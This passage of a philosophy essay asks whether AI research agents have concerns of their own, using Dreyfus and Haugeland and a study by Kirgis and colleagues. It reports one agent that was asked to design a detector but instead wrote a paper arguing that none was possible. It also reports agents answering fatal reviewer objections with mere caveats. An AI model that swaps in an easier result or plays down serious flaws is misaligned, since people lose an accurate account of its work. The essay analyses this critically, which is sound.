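One test of whether an agent has goals of its own is to remove the purpose of its search partway through. If the physician writes that the patient has stopped taking the pill and his fingers are warm, a well-designed agent drops all its sub-questions, because they mattered only as steps towards warming the patient's fingers. A pharmacologist who had become curious about the pill might keep reading.

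A hired assistant would probably stop too, but nobody would conclude that she has no concerns, because we would look for them in her life outside the task. Choosing good sub-questions is weak evidence either way, since people do it both for purposes they care about and for purposes they are paid to serve, and a program can evidently do some of it too.

Harder cases arise when an agent departs from the purpose it was given. The second agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to design a detector but ended up arguing that one was impossible. Its instructions required a paper and gave it no way to report failure, and a negative result was the easiest paper to write. As the researchers suggest, that requirement may well explain the change, which could otherwise look like a preference of the agent's own.

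The way the agents handled criticism is better evidence for Dreyfus and Haugeland's view than the failures of ordinary search engines, because the agents had the relevant information and still didn't act on it properly. An agent that has the fatal objection and gives it about the same weight as a remark on formatting seems to lack the sense of what matters that Dreyfus and Haugeland attribute to beings with something at stake. A doctoral student whose career depended on the paper would have been alarmed by the tenth rejection.

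The Codex run counts against the version of this explanation in which a stake helps mainly by making people persist. The outer loop didn't let the agent give up while it had money left, but the agent still made most of the same mistakes. Dreyfus and Haugeland can answer that restarting a program doesn't make it care, and that caring changes what a person notices as well as how long she works.

Lack of knowledge is still a possible explanation. The agents may not have learned how large an experiment has to be for a null result to be informative, or what reviewers at a good conference consider a fatal flaw. Researchers learn such things over years, largely by having their own papers rejected. The study had no comparison group of capable people who were new to the two questions and cared a lot about the result. If such people also settled too early and answered serious criticism with caveats,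 we could infer little about concerns from the agents' failures. If they did much better with the same information, Dreyfus and Haugeland would have a stronger case.
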